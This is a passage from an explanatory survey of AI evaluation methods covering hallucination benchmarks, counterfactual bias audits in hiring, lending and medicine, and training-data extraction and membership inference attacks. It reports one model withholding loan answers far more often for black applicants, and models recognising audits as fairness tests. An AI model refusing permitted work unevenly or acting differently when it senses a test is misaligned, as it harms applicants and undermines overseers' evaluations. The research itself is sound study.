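These results all depend on the accuracy of the automatic judge. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content decisions. The judge agreed with the students' consensus on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content decisions. Two other automatic judges scored lower on content, at 81.8% and 84.9%. With so few claims, the margin of error on the 87.9% is about six percentage points in each direction, and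 probably more, because claims from the same answer are not independent.

### What models do when they do not know

Figures for current models come from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall in six fields, including law, health and business. Models may decline to answer. The hallucination rate is

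$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

This formula measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, a behavior that right-or-wrong grading encourages. Because the formula excludes correct answers, it does not measure how often a user will receive a wrong answer.

Suppose two models each get 100 questions. Model A answers 90 correctly and 8 incorrectly, and declines 2. Model B answers 40 correctly and 6 incorrectly, and declines 54.

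| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 8 of 10, or 80% | 6 of 60, or 10% |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 8 | 6 |
| Share of the answers given that are wrong | 8 of 98, or 8% | 6 of 46, or 13% |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 82 | 34 |

Model A's hallucination rate is eight times Model B's, but an answer from Model A is more likely to be correct. Model B usually declines to answer when it can't answer correctly, which is an advantage if nobody will check the answers.

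In November, the hallucination rate at maximum reasoning effort was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50%, also at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had rates of 11% and 4% at high effort.

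Anyone who read only those numbers might conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra is about fifteen times as unreliable as Gemini 4 Argon. But Astra also knew more than every other model except Claude Fable 5.2, so it had fewer questions left to guess at. A fairer comparison needs the number of right answers too, and for some models it is possible to work this out. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions. If *a* is the share answered correctly and *h* the hallucination rate, then

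$$\text{net score} = a - h(1-a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{\text{net score} + h}{1 + h}$$

with the net score written as a fraction. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 one of 48. Carbon therefore got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and Opus 5.5 about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus 5.5 knew more, but it gave one wrong answer for every four right ones, against one for every thirteen from Carbon.

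Which is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, Carbon leads by 54 to 48. If it loses three times as many, Carbon leads by about 45 to 13. Gemini 4 Argon looks more like Model B. Three other models had the top net scores, the lowest of which was 46, so Argon's was no higher than that. A model with a 4% hallucination rate scores 46 or less only if it gets at most about 48% of the questions right.

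Hallucination rates have changed quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy rose by four points, so the improvement did not come from declining questions that the model could have answered. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the 59% reported for GPT-6.2 Astra in November comes from a different question set and does not show that the newer model hallucinates more.

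These tests are a reasonable guide to how a chatbot performs when it answers a doctor's quick factual question from memory, but a weaker one for products that look things up before answering, as most legal research software does.

### Legal research tools and legal agents

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested whether looking up sources prevents hallucination in legal answers. The title refers to LexisNexis's advertising of "hallucination-free" linked citations. The researchers put just over 200 legal questions to three commercial products that retrieve documents from legal databases before they answer, and to GPT-4 without such a database. They wrote the test plan before running the test and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it stated something false or claimed support from a source that did not provide it.

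Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4 on 43%. Retrieval clearly helped, but the products still hallucinated often. The advertising promised links to real cases, which protect a lawyer against reference failures but not content failures.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of the questions, but their rates differ widely when only complete answers are counted. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, so about one in five of its complete answers was hallucinated. Ask Practical Law AI gave complete answers to fewer than 40% of the questions, and more than two fifths of those answers were hallucinated.

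Some questions contained a false premise. One was why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court decision that legalized same-sex marriage nationwide. She joined the majority, but Ask Practical Law AI did not correct the mistake.

The researchers ran these tests in 2024, so the figures should not be used to judge the same products today. Fan and colleagues later took most of their legal questions from these tests, and the models they tested with search still had rates of 33.0% and 35.6%. These rates do not show a lack of improvement, because Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers, while Fan and colleagues counted single claims. If one of ten claims in an answer is false, Magesh and colleagues' method counts one failure out of one, and Fan and colleagues' method counts one out of ten.

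Newer legal tools often work as agents, which break a task into steps, run searches and build an answer from the results. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 18 agents for errors at every step. Most were general models running in one of three software frameworks. The 3,414 tasks, all in Chinese law, ranged from exam questions to analysis of whole cases. The researchers used a judge model to check the full record of each run, including searches and intermediate reasoning, for 27 kinds of error. Nineteen concern the law, such as inventing a statute, getting a deadline wrong or ignoring an exception. The other eight concern the agent's procedure, such as misreading a search result or forgetting what the user asked.

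The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro in a framework that alternates between reasoning and searching, made at least one error in 89.0% of runs, and the worst agent did so in 98.7%.

These figures are high partly because of the study's design. Zhou and colleagues define "hallucination" broadly enough to include skipping a step or drawing a conclusion too early, which are faults but not false statements presented as fact. Fan and colleagues explicitly exclude errors of reasoning from their own count. The questions were also deliberately hard. For questions with a fixed answer, the researchers kept only those that six other models had got wrong on all four attempts.

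Finally, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of things checked. If an agent had a 10% chance of making each of the 19 kinds of legal error, and the errors were independent, the share of runs with at least one would be

$$1 - 0.9^{19} \approx 86\%$$

Among the real errors, confusing the rank of two legal sources and confusing two schools of legal doctrine occurred together about seven times as often as expected by chance. Wrong deadlines and wrong routes of appeal occurred together nearly three times as often as expected by chance, so a supervising lawyer who finds a wrong deadline should also recheck the route of appeal.

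More worryingly, an average of 68% of the correct answers to questions with a fixed answer rested on reasoning with at least one legal error. This share varied little between agents, from 61% to 78%, while the share with a procedural error ranged from 7% to 85%. Better software can apparently fix an agent's procedure more easily than its knowledge of the law. The 68% is probably higher than it would be on ordinary work, because the test kept only very hard questions, where correct answers are more likely to be lucky. Even so, anyone who checks only the final answer would miss all of these errors, whether they are grading a test or reviewing a legal memo.

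The rate of legal errors also varied by task. Errors appeared in nearly every run of open-ended case analysis, compared with 81% of runs that predicted a judgment and 82% of runs that answered a legal knowledge question. Longer outputs contain more statements that could be wrong. The error rate was 95% in criminal procedure, which involves deadlines and required steps, and 65% in general legal theory.

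### Clinical notes and planted details

Much of the everyday use of AI in medicine is to summarize a conversation that has just taken place, so testers can check the summary against a record. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians labeled every sentence in AI-written consultation notes from 18 setups. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that sells an AI scribe.

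The rate of 1.47% per sentence mentioned earlier comes from 191 hallucinations. Of these, 43% were fabrications and another 30% were errors of negation, in which the note reverses what was said. For example, a note might say that the patient denies chest pain when the patient had complained of it. This error is easy to miss because it looks like a routine entry.

Asgari and colleagues also checked the notes for omissions. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the clinicians thought 1,712 (3.45%) had been wrongly left out of the notes. They rated only 16.7% of these omissions as major, compared with 44% of the hallucinations. But omissions were so much more numerous that they produced 286 major errors, compared with 84 from hallucinations. Testing the scribe for hallucinations alone would have missed more than three quarters of the major errors.

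The researchers greatly reduced major errors by rewriting the instructions and changing the order of the steps, bringing the error rate below those that earlier studies had found in notes written by people. This is encouraging, but the comparison is indirect because the earlier studies used different consultations.

*Multi-model assurance analysis* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025, *Communications Medicine*) tested whether AI models accept false medical details in a prompt. The researchers wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test, physical sign or disease that does not exist. A response counted as a hallucination if the model treated the invented detail as real, for instance by explaining what the test result meant. With ordinary instructions, the six models did this in 50% to 82% of cases.

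Telling the models to use only clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to always pick the most likely next word, which makes their output less random, had no significant effect. Fan and colleagues found the same for two newer models, so this setting is not a promising remedy.

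These results seem to conflict with Fan and colleagues' finding that models usually decline when asked about something that doesn't exist. Omar and colleagues used older models, which may partly explain the difference. The form of the question probably matters too. When a user asks directly about a fictitious paper, the main issue is whether it exists. But an invented blood test in a case history appears as something the doctor has already established, and the model's task is to interpret it. Mistakes in real referrals and charts also appear as established facts.

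The 50% to 82% range applies to cases that contain a false detail. The rate in a clinic would be that figure multiplied by the share of real prompts that contain a false detail. If that share were 1 in 100, a model that accepted 66% of false details would repeat a false detail in about 0.7% of its responses.

### Why the published rates differ so much

Each of these tests reports a hallucination or error rate, but no two use the same numerator and denominator.

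| Test | What counts as a failure | Divided by | Published rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | A cited claim whose source is wrong or does not support it | Cited claims in the sample (for coding, all answers) | 30.2% to 85.1%, averaged over subjects |
| Artificial Analysis | A wrong answer | Questions not answered correctly | 4% to 59% for the autumn 2026 models above |
| Magesh and colleagues | An answer with a false or unsupported statement | All questions | 17% to 33% for legal products |
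| Zhou and colleagues | A run with at least one of 27 kinds of error | All runs | 89.0% to 98.7% |
| Asgari and colleagues | A sentence that the consultation does not support | All sentences in the notes | 1.47% |
| Omar and colleagues | A response that treats a planted detail as real | Responses to cases with a planted detail | 50% to 82% with ordinary instructions |

The error rate depends on the unit counted, as it did for errors per sentence and per note. If a firm checks 100 memos of 30 claims each and finds one false claim in each of 30 memos and none in the rest, its vendor can truthfully report an error rate of 1% by counting claims, while a critic can report 30% by counting memos.

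The difficulty of the questions can matter even more. On LongFact, an older test that asks for long answers about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of around 1% without web access. On HalluHard, GPT-5 averaged 71.8%. Fan and colleagues made HalluHard difficult because models were already scoring close to the maximum on older tests, and half of its research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. This is a sensible way to compare models, since a test they all pass can't rank them, but a firm that wants to predict how often a model will hallucinate in ordinary work would do better to test it on a sample of the firm's own questions.

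Most of these rates also count minor and serious errors alike. The instructions to the HalluHard judge require every detail of a legal citation to match, so a real case with the wrong year fails the reference check just as an invented case does. A description that the source only partly supports fails the content check. A court would treat these errors very differently. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of 120 legal tasks that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, accounts for severity by giving no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This is closer to how a client would see the work, but it requires a judgment about which errors are material.

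Errors by the judge model distort the rates too, and they do so most when hallucinations are rare. Let *r* be the true rate, *m* the share of hallucinations that the judge misses and *f* the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = r(1-m) + (1-r)f$$

If *m* and *f* are both 12%, which would fit the 87.9% agreement on content in HalluHard, a true failure rate of 50% would be measured as 50%, because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. A true rate of 2% would be measured as 13.5%, nearly seven times the true rate. On the same assumption, the 29.5% content failure rate of Opus 4.5 with search would correspond to a true rate of about 23%. This correction is only illustrative, since the agreement figure does not show how the judge's mistakes divide between the two kinds. But as models improve, the judge's errors will account for a growing share of the measured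 failure rate.

The problem is worse for tests that count any error in a long piece of work. If a judge checks each run for 27 kinds of error and has a 2% chance of a false alarm on each kind, it will wrongly flag about 42% of flawless runs.

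## Tests that change only a person's identity

In a counterfactual audit, a tester gives a model the same case under different identities and compares its answers, which can reveal bias that no single answer would show. Economists first used this method on employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. Models are easier to test than employers because a tester can start a fresh session for every request, whereas a recruiter who received one résumé under forty names would notice.

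### From one case to a measured gap

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, uses a definition of fairness that fits this design. In simplified form, a model treats a person fairly if, for every possible output *y*,

$$\Pr[\text{output } y \mid \text{case } x,\ \text{identity } a] = \Pr[\text{output } y \mid \text{case } x,\ \text{identity } a']$$

The case *x* is the same on both sides, and only the identity changes from *a* to *a′*.

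Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this kind of test with 6,006 real US job postings. They created four pairs of candidates for each posting. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each of 14 models acted as a hiring manager, looking at one candidate at a time and deciding yes or no on a phone interview. This produced 24,024 pairs of decisions per model.

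A test meant to change only a person's identity can easily change other parts of the case by accident. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reworded the instructions in one part of their hiring audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, and black names then seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. In that part of the sample, the black names happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared similar applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

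Suppose a bank runs 100 loan files through a model, each once with a white-sounding name and once with a black-sounding one.

| | Approved with the black-sounding name | Refused with the black-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with the white-sounding name | 50 | 10 |
| Refused with the white-sounding name | 4 | 36 |

The model approves 60 files under the white-sounding names and 54 under the black-sounding ones. The difference in rates is 6 percentage points, and the ratio of rates is 54/60, or 0.90. The share of files whose decision flips is (10 + 4)/100, or 14%.

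These measures can give very different impressions of the same data. The ratio depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals (46 refusals against 40 is a ratio of 1.15), and when the outcome is rare, a small difference can produce a large ratio. The 50% advantage in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment was a difference of about 3.2 percentage points, because few applicants of either race got a callback.

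The flip share doesn't measure which group the flips favour. If seven of the 14 flips had favoured each group, the model would be erratic but would favour neither group overall. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Llama-3.1-8B changed its decision in 15.2% of pairs, but most of those flips cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.0 points in favour of black names.

Only the flipped files show which group the model favours. If the name made no difference, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used, compares the two counts of flips, *b* and *c*:

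$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

This statistic exceeds 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time. The bank's 10 and 4 give 25/14, or about 1.8, so its 6-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 files in the same proportions, the result would be 24.9, and chance would be a very poor explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the white name in 953 flipped pairs and the black name in 443, which gives about 186.

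### Noise and repeated testing

Models also change their answers when nothing in the prompt has changed. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues, who re-ran identical prompts on AI agents that make clinical decisions. One agent changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of runs overall, with rates of 2.2% for escalation to intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled substances. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If an auditor finds that 14% of decisions change with the patient's race, they need to know how many would change when the same prompt is re-run.

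In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added six descriptions of the patient's identity to medical exam questions, and 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) changed. That is within the range of those re-run rates, so part of the change may be noise. The tasks are too different to isolate the effect of identity by subtracting a re-run rate from the 20.3%.

Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor makes 36 independent comparisons and no bias exists, a 5% threshold will produce at least one false alarm 84% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, so they required a p-value below 0.05/14, or 0.0036, and two of their apparent racial gaps were no longer statistically significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, another common correction, is less strict and limits the expected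 share of false alarms among the reported findings.

### Emergency and pain care

The best-known medical audit is *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine* by Omar, Soffer and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York. According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients. These differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

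The study's most quoted figure is that models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, but accounts differ on the baseline. Healthcare Innovation reports six to seven times more often than clinically indicated, while *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports six to seven times more often than for other groups. If the models recommended assessments twice as often as clinically indicated for everyone else, a sixfold excess over clinical need would be only a threefold gap between groups.

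Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, ran a similar test with 12 models and found the opposite pattern. They wrote 100 emergency cases of dizziness, each in a neutral version and 33 versions with a social label. They asked each model five yes-or-no questions about every version, ten times each, for a total of 2.04 million responses. The models recommended mental health referral 12.2 percentage points less often for black transgender women than for the neutral patient, and 7.7 points less often for homeless patients. They recommended brain scans 4.0 points more often for low-income patients. The two studies used different cases and models, which may explain the reversal. Whatever the reason, a hospital can't assume it knows the direction of a model's bias and adjust for it.

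Young and Matthews found almost no differences by patients' race or sex. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with reasoning on or off, using six acute-pain cases of their own and 50 that clinicians had written. The patient was a man or woman of one of four races, which the prompt either stated or signalled only through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across all the models. When the correction was applied to each model separately, the few differences that remained significant favoured black patients.

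A null result may only mean that a test was too small, so the margins of error matter. Young and Matthews' evidence on pain ratings is convincing for the clinicians' cases, where they could rule out differences larger than a quarter of a point, on a scale of 0 to 10, in 237 of 238 comparisons. Their evidence on opioids is much weaker, because the first of their two studies could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity, with the same white male patients receiving the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

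Tests that vary only race may also miss harmful bias. Young and Matthews describe an audit of emergency triage that compared the priorities that models assigned with patients' later outcomes. A psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance status did not.

### Summaries of care records

Rickman tested a subtler kind of output, summaries of real records. He took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London, used Llama 3 to make a copy of each with the person's sex swapped, and had four models summarize both versions at six length settings. Two of the models dated from 2019, and the other two were small versions of Llama 3 and Google's Gemma from 2024.

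Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women, but Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms for men. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned "subsequent health complications".

The models rarely made up illnesses for the men. Rickman searched every summary for 54 medical terms and found a term that was absent from the original record only 18 times in about 1.6 million opportunities. Instead, Gemma mostly left things out of the women's summaries, so a reviewer checking one for false statements would have found nothing wrong.

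Tools for measuring bias can be biased too. Rickman first tried three programs that score how positive a text sounds, and dropped one because it gave different scores to original records that were identical except for the person's sex.

### Mortgage applications

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) varied the applicant's race and credit score in 1,000 real US mortgage applications, using two races and three scores, for *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for applicants labelled black than for identical applicants labelled white, and it recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points reduced approvals by the same amount. At the recommended rates, a black borrower with a weak credit score of 654 and an average-sized loan would pay about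 $35,700 more in interest over 30 years than an identical white borrower.

All eight models tested recommended higher interest rates for black applicants. Claude 3 Opus also gave a usable answer for only 74% of black applicants, compared with nearly 100% of white ones. When it gave no usable answer, it often explained that race should not be a factor in lending. This caution may be well meant, but withholding an answer because of an applicant's race is still unequal treatment.

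The gap was much smaller when the file gave a name instead of a race. Black-sounding names reduced approvals by 1.3 points and raised interest rates by 0.10 points. Listing the city with the largest share of black residents in the state, rather than the smallest, raised rates by 0.06 points and had no clear effect on approvals.

Bowen and colleagues then added an instruction to "use no bias". With race still in the file, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared and its interest rate gap fell by about 60%, from 0.35 to 0.14 points, which still left black borrowers paying more. An instruction to comply with fair lending laws worked less well, cutting the approval gap by about 70% and the rate gap by about 30%. Adding one sentence to a prompt is easy, so a lender that uses a language model has little excuse for not trying it.

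Slides by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) on the same research compare black and white borrowers in 1,000 approved loans. Black borrowers fell behind on payments 1.1 percentage points more often, but the margin of error was about 8 points either way, so this can't settle whether race predicted defaults. The models' recommendations are better evidence. After allowing for credit score, debts and the size of the loan relative to the property, the model set black borrowers' interest rates 0.43 points higher when it was given their race. When it wasn't, the difference was 0.055 points, which could be chance, so the label accounted for nearly all of the gap.

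These models date from 2023 and 2024. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap in loan approvals from five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They varied only the applicants' names, so their study doesn't show how the newer models would respond to a file that states the applicant's race.

### Résumés

Gao and colleagues found that racial bias in hiring had changed direction in newer models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, compared with a 1.6-point gap in a large field experiment with Fortune 500 employers. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names. Seven significantly favoured black names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points, even after Bonferroni correction.

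The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap by race or sex.

The researchers suspect that developers' later training first overcorrected a bias from the pretraining text and then came closer to neutral. This is plausible, but their evidence for the original bias comes from a single model. A model's size may matter as well as its release date, since Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of black names and the much bigger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had almost none. A preference for black or female applicants is also bias under the definition used here, because the résumés were the same.

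Earlier results had been mixed. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) found moderate race and gender disparities in assessments of would-be teachers. Vohra and Ravikiran count it among the studies in which models favoured women and minorities, and they list several others in which models penalized minority applicants.

One possible explanation was the form of the question. In FairFund-Bench, a test based on requests for charitable aid, models had favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names on 12 profiles in each field and had five models rate each applicant, make a yes-or-no decision, and rank applicants in groups of four.

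None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the reversal did not appear. Ratings favored black names by 0.047 points on the five-point scale, which was not significant after correction. The gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.2 percentage points, within the margin of error. To check that the method could detect bias, the researchers added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.5 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.1 or less from zero. The test could therefore have missed a small bias, particularly in lending and triage rankings.

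The order of the list mattered at least as much as race. The first candidate listed gained 0.11 positions, about twice the largest effect of race on the rankings, although that difference could be due to chance. A recruiter can deal with the effect of order by shuffling the list and asking again.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) likewise reports no overall difference in scores when researchers put Indian men's and women's names on résumés. Some combinations of model and job showed possible gaps. In a test of many combinations, a few will appear biased by chance, so an employer who finds a gap should repeat the test on new résumés before acting on it.

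### Names, labels and dialect

Most of these newer hiring and lending results depend on names, which are a weak signal of identity. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported that language models made covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone, and responded more favorably when a prompt stated a person's race than when it conveyed race indirectly. An audit that used only explicit racial labels would have missed the dialect bias.

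*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up on more recent models, also with Hofmann as a senior author. The researchers sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. They signalled that the user was black or white in four ways: a first name, an explicit label, earlier conversations by real users from that group, and a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English. For example, "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss".

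Signaling a user's race through names or earlier conversations made little difference on average between black and white users, but labels and dialect often made a difference. With some cues, GPT-5.2's legal advice was more likely to tell black users than white users that the treatment they described was illegal, and with other cues it was less likely to.

The researchers also compared how each cue shifted the answers to each question. Two lists of black names shifted them in nearly the same way (a correlation of about 0.99), but the correlation between dialect and the other cues was only about 0.49. Answers were more similar between black and white users whose race was signalled in the same way (0.98) than between users of the same race whose race was signalled in different ways (0.66). A model that passes an audit with names may therefore fail one with dialect, so a bank whose customers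 type their own messages should test both.

*What's in a Name?* (2024) found pervasive bias in models' advice about people with different names, while Tonneau and colleagues found little name-based bias in 2026. Models may have improved, but the two studies also tested different kinds of advice, so it is hard to tell whether bias has fallen over time.

### Whether a fuller case changes the result

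Tessler and colleagues found that the gaps shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. The mortgage results fit this pattern, as GPT-4 Turbo's racial gap in approvals was 8.5 points on average but 13.3 points for applicants with weak credit scores. Identity can most easily change a decision that is already close, and a model will approve a very strong application whatever the name on it. Professionals should therefore expect the most bias in borderline cases, where they are also most likely to want a second opinion.

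More realistic documents could have the opposite effect, because they carry more clues to identity. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of names in AI-written résumé summaries, describes the bias it measured with synthetic résumés as a likely lower bound on real bias, since real résumés also differ in style and wording. That is reasonable for hiring but unproven. In pain care, greater realism made no visible difference. Young and Matthews found no gaps in their own cases or the clinicians', and an earlier study they describe found none when GPT-4 and Gemini assessed 40 real hospital cases.

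### What a swapped name or label can't show

Because only the person's identity changes between prompts, a well-run audit supports the claim that this change caused the difference in the model's output. People who accept that claim can still disagree about what the difference means.

A name may suggest class as well as race. A model that marks down "Tyrone" may be responding to the income or neighbourhood the name suggests, and Vohra and Ravikiran concede that their design can't separate race from class. Auditors can reduce the problem by using many names per group and stating the relevant facts. Bowen and colleagues' files already gave each applicant's income, debts and credit score, which left little legitimate reason to infer wealth from a name. They also tested an explicit label, which doesn't suggest a particular family background, and found a larger gap. Which association the model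 used matters less to the applicant who pays more than to whoever has to fix the model.

In medicine, some personal attributes should affect a model's advice. Sex changes the likely causes of abdominal pain, and a homeless patient may need a hospital bed because she has nowhere to recover. Auditors can exclude such cases, as Rickman did with records that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence, and as Tonneau and colleagues did with symptoms for which the right advice depends on sex or race. The Mount Sinai researchers instead compared the models with a baseline from physicians. This keeps the harder cases in the test, but it makes any bias among the physicians part of the standard.

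Outside medicine, people may also disagree about whether a difference is unfair. *What's in a Name?* describes a hypothetical model that gives more cautious investment advice to racial minorities. If they have less wealth on average, that advice might suit some of them better than the advice the model gives everyone else. The simplest reply is that the model should ask clients about their wealth instead of inferring it from their names.

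Models may also recognize the test and show less bias than they otherwise would. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applicants with names of different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. The researchers then spread the names across applicants of varying quality, so that no single prompt looked like an audit. Only 2% of answers to the same open question mentioned fairness, and there was still no significant racial gap. It is therefore unlikely that recognizing the test had masked a large bias, at least when names signal race.

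Finally, a difference in a model's output doesn't always change how people are treated. A social worker who reads Gemma's vague summary will usually still visit the woman and see what she needs. Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect the visit to undo the whole effect, because the summary may already have influenced how urgent her case seemed. An audit of the model can't measure how much reviewers correct. If the model's approval rates differ by 6 percentage points and loan officers reverse half of the refusals caused by the applicant's name, the gap falls to 3 points, but it stays at 6 if they accept every recommendation, as automation bias might lead them to do. Where software rejects résumés before anyone reads them, a difference in output directly affects who is rejected.

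A model can pass all of these tests and still produce unequal results. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company's loan pricing, found that even an algorithm that is neutral on its face can create substantial racial and gender disparities. This can happen when the model predicts repayment less accurately for one group than for another. Changing the name on an application will not reveal this difference in accuracy, because the model gives the same wrong answer under both names. To find it, the lender has to compare the model's predictions with who actually repaid.

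## Tests of whether models reveal their training data

Researchers test for training-data leakage in two main ways. In an extraction test, they try to make a model reproduce a passage from its training data, either by supplying the opening words or by letting it write freely. In a membership inference test, they already have a record, such as a patient's file, and try to tell from the model's behaviour whether the developer trained the model on it.

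Extraction can reveal information the attacker did not have, while membership inference reveals only that the developer used a particular record in training. That can still be enough to cause harm. If a hospital trained a model only on files from its HIV clinic, anyone who confirms that a neighbour's file was among them learns that the neighbour attended the clinic.

### Why average accuracy can hide the risk

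A membership inference attack gives each record a score, and the attacker flags every record above some threshold as a member of the training data. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members flagged. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should judge an attack by its true positive rate when the false positive rate is very low, such as 0.1%. Most earlier attacks did poorly on that measure.

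Suppose two attackers each examine 1,000 people whose data was used to train a model (members) and 1,000 whose data was not. The first is right about 55% of the people in each group but is never certain about anyone. The second identifies 100 members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, so she is right about 1,050 of the 2,000 people, or 52.5%. Judged by average accuracy, the second attacker seems less dangerous, even though she is the only one who has exposed anyone.

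Many studies report the AUC, which is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. One attack in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) had an AUC of 0.72 but found only 5.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

The reliability of a flag also depends on what share of the people tested were in the training data. If 100 of 10,000 patients were in it, that attack would flag about 5 of them and 99 of the others, so only about one flag in 20 would be correct. If half the patients were in it, 84% of flags would be correct.

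### Text extracted from commercial models

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues carried out the first training-data extraction attack on a large language model in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). They chose GPT-2 because its training text came from public sources, so they could check matches without exposing private files, according to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023). They had the model generate text freely, then checked the passages that looked most like memorized text. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that early attacks extracted hundreds of passages word for word, some rare and sensitive. Milad Nasr and colleagues later extracted training text from ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023).

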